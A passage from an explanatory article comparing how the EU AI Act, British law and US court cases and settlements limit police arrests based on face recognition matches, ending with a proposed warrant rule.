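The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A wrongful arrest can take much longer to become public. Kimberlee Williams's case became public about five years after police arrested her, and a force that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record of the search by then.

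### Two people and the same two pictures

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified the result.

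The word "separately" should prevent a second reviewer from simply countersigning the first one's decision. But the rule does not require the reviewers to check anything beyond the pictures, so both can still mistake a close likeness for a match.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A stadium with permission to use face recognition would therefore need two people to confirm a match before its guards turned someone away. In a country that used the exception, police might need only one before an arrest, although a wrong arrest does far more harm than wrongly refusing someone entry to a stadium.

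Two other provisions limit police even where the exception applies. Article 26(10) forbids them from using the output of a search of recorded images as the sole basis for a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone. Article 5 sets the same rule for searches of live camera footage, which police may run in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The Article 5 rule has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

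The provision's effect depends largely on the meaning of "solely". If an officer glances at a match and agrees with it, a police lawyer could argue that the decision rested partly on the officer's judgment. Under that interpretation, the provision would require only that a person look at the match. A court could instead interpret it as requiring evidence from outside the pictures, which would protect people much better.

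### One officer's decision in Britain

Britain has no statute specifically about police face recognition. According to POST, common law, general legislation, codes of practice and police policies govern its use, and the College of Policing provides procedural guidance. Under these rules, officers judge live alerts and an operator reviews search results.

No statute requires a second reviewer or specifies what evidence must support a match. To arrest someone, a British officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect them of an offence. Legislation does not settle whether a face match alone can provide those grounds, which matters in cases such as Alvi Choudhury's.

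In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live face recognition was unlawful. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software had a racial or gender bias, as equality law required. The force pointed out that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges agreed that this was an important safeguard but found that it did not satisfy the equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

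By the same reasoning, the Home Office could not meet that duty just by promising that trained staff will review biased results from the Police National Database. Someone must also test the software and act on the findings.

In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had held after a false alert near London Bridge, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The force's own announcement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports that the court found the policy compatible with human rights law and its safeguards clear, precise and effective.

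The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, stressed in the announcement that trained officers review every alert before taking action. He added that the cameras had produced 12 false alerts in the previous year, none of which led to an arrest. The lack of arrests is reassuring, but it does not account for stops such as Thompson's.

The judgment settles whether one force's policy is lawful, but it doesn't measure how many false alerts officers catch. According to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026, and the government plans to extend it to the rest.

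In February 2026 the government closed a consultation on a new legal framework to replace the present "patchwork" of laws and make the rules easier to understand. It has since announced a plan for guardrails and oversight, but police will have no new statutory duties until Parliament passes legislation. A statute that only repeated the promise of officer review would not specify what an officer must find out before making an arrest.

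### A match as a lead

Some American police policies treat a face match only as a lead, which can start an investigation but cannot justify an arrest. The distinction comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime.

Reno's police had no policy on face recognition in September 2023, when security guards at the Peppermill casino stopped Jason Killinger. The casino's software had matched him with a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger had several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes what followed, based largely on his lawsuit.

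The officer, Richard Jager, called his supervisor about the conflict between the software and the documents. The supervisor told him to arrest Killinger so that a fingerprint search could establish who he was. Jager suspected that Killinger was conspiring with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department. Fingerprints were a good independent check, but police should have checked them before making an arrest. According to the complaint, Jager later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

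### What the Kentucky court decided

A lead-only policy did not prevent a similar mistake in Florence, Kentucky. In August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank there. The teller refused because she or he thought the man's driving licence was fake. Security cameras recorded his face clearly.

*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the case in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, reports that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, searched with a still from the footage. The software returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons he did not record, that the profile was Osorio's. Both men were Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and complexions differed.

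Kilmer got an arrest warrant after writing that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and that it matched the man in the video. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

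Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Kilmer had a warrant, which normally defeats a claim of wrongful arrest. But that defence fails if the officer obtained the warrant by making misleading statements, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the application would have been too weak without them. Meredith found that only the reference to investigative tools and the matching photographs linked Osorio to the crime. The rest of the application described what had happened at the bank.

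Kilmer cited an earlier case in which a court held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody in it had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the information had come from an FBI file, which the judge considered a very different source from unchecked AI output.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no court had ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that existing cases prohibited arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the violation would have been obvious even without those cases.

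The judge imagined a detective who carries a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, and asks it about each passer-by until an answer implicates one of them. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable, but he saw little difference in principle between blindly trusting it and blindly trusting the toy.

The comparison works for unquestioning trust, but it is less useful for weighing a match alongside other evidence. A match from good software can be strong evidence, unlike the toy's answers, which carry no information. An officer with a match needs to know how much more evidence is required.

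The ruling does not answer that question, because at this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, including the claim that Kilmer exercised no independent judgment. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet found him liable. He could still obtain immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges.

Meredith also did not have to decide whether an honest and careful comparison of the two pictures, or a line-up, would count as corroboration. He did not prohibit police from searching with face recognition. Because he sits in a trial court, other judges can find his reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

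In Ohio, Cleveland police identified Qeyeon Tolbert as a homicide suspect through a face match, then obtained a warrant to search an apartment linked to him. According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, an appeal court found in 2025 that the police had not violated his right to a truthful warrant application. The dispute was continuing in April 2026, when NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, argued in a brief that the detective had made intentionally or recklessly false statements. As in Osorio's case, the argument is partly about what the police told the judge, because a judge who doesn't know there was a face search can't ask about the weaknesses of the match.

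### When a line-up counts as corroboration

Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit for a carjacking. Police had run a face search on video from a petrol station and put her photograph in a line-up, where the victim identified her. In August 2025 the judge ruled in favour of LaShauntia Oliver, the officer who had sought the warrant, and rejected Woodruff's request for a partial ruling in her favour (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

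Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) gives the main reasons for the dismissal. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that Oliver, the officer, lacked probable cause, and Oliver was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

The two rulings are legally compatible. The judge in Osorio's case had to accept the complaint's allegations, while the judge in Woodruff's case could examine the evidence. Oliver also had an identification by the victim. But a line-up built around a search result largely repeats the match, so a force could satisfy a general requirement for "corroboration" without any independent evidence.

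Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams closes that gap for the city's own police, who arrested him in 2020 over a shoplifting case after a face search. The ACLU filed a complaint for him, arguing that police must establish probable cause with reliable evidence independent of the match. It also quoted the police chief at the time, who had called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000, according to Insurance Journal, and changed its rules.

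Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

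Under these rules, police could not have arrested Woodruff solely because the victim picked her photograph. They would have needed other evidence, such as a phone record placing her near the carjacking, before showing the victim that photograph.

### What happens when police ignore a rule

A rule protects people better if it specifies the evidence police need, leaves a record that somebody else can inspect, and has consequences for those who ignore it. The table applies these tests to five of the rules.

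| Rule | Evidence needed besides the match | Record | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU two-person rule | None | Logs identify both reviewers | Fines, if the country allows them against public bodies |
| Metropolitan Police review of alerts | None specified | Public log of alerts and outcomes, without officers' reasons | A complaint or lawsuit |
| Florence police policy | Further investigation, of no particular kind | The judge who issued the warrant did not learn of the search | A lawsuit against the detective |
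| Detroit settlement | Independent and reliable evidence, before any line-up | Audit of earlier warrant cases | Enforcement by a court |
| Fargo policy since the Lipps case | Independent evidence, with examples but no definition | A supervisor's review of the case | The supervisor can hold the case back from the prosecutor |

EU fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force could breach them without paying a fine.

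Lawsuits are slow and uncertain. Williams waited more than four years for his settlement. Randal Reid spent six days in jail over handbags stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and later received $200,000. Biometric Update reports that police identified him as a suspect solely from a face match. Such payments usually come from public funds, and the officer who skipped the check may have left the job by then.

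Even if police ignore a policy, it can help the person they arrest to sue them. Meredith reasoned that the Florence policy had put Kilmer on notice that he couldn't rely on AI alone. Fargo had no written policy when its police sought Angela Lipps's arrest, and the city and its detective are now claiming qualified immunity, among other defences. Biometric Update gives them a reasonable chance of winning, because official guidance to use face recognition responsibly is not a legal restriction. It would be perverse if a force could improve its position in court by never writing a policy. Other judges would prevent that if they adopted Meredith's view that the violation was obvious.

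ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

A rule that passed all three tests could be short:

After a face search, an officer may not apply for an arrest warrant until the file contains evidence, independent of the suspect's appearance, that links the suspect to the crime. A line-up or a comparison of photographs does not count. The application must disclose the search and attach both pictures. A supervisor must refuse any application that does not comply and record the reason.

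Osorio's warrant would not have met the requirement in the rule's first sentence. The rule would not suit live cameras, because officers can't compile a file while a suspect walks away. For live alerts, a force could require officers to check the person's name and date of birth against the police record before an arrest, and to call a supervisor if the documents contradict the match. The supervisor would need the authority to let the person go and a clear instruction to do so.
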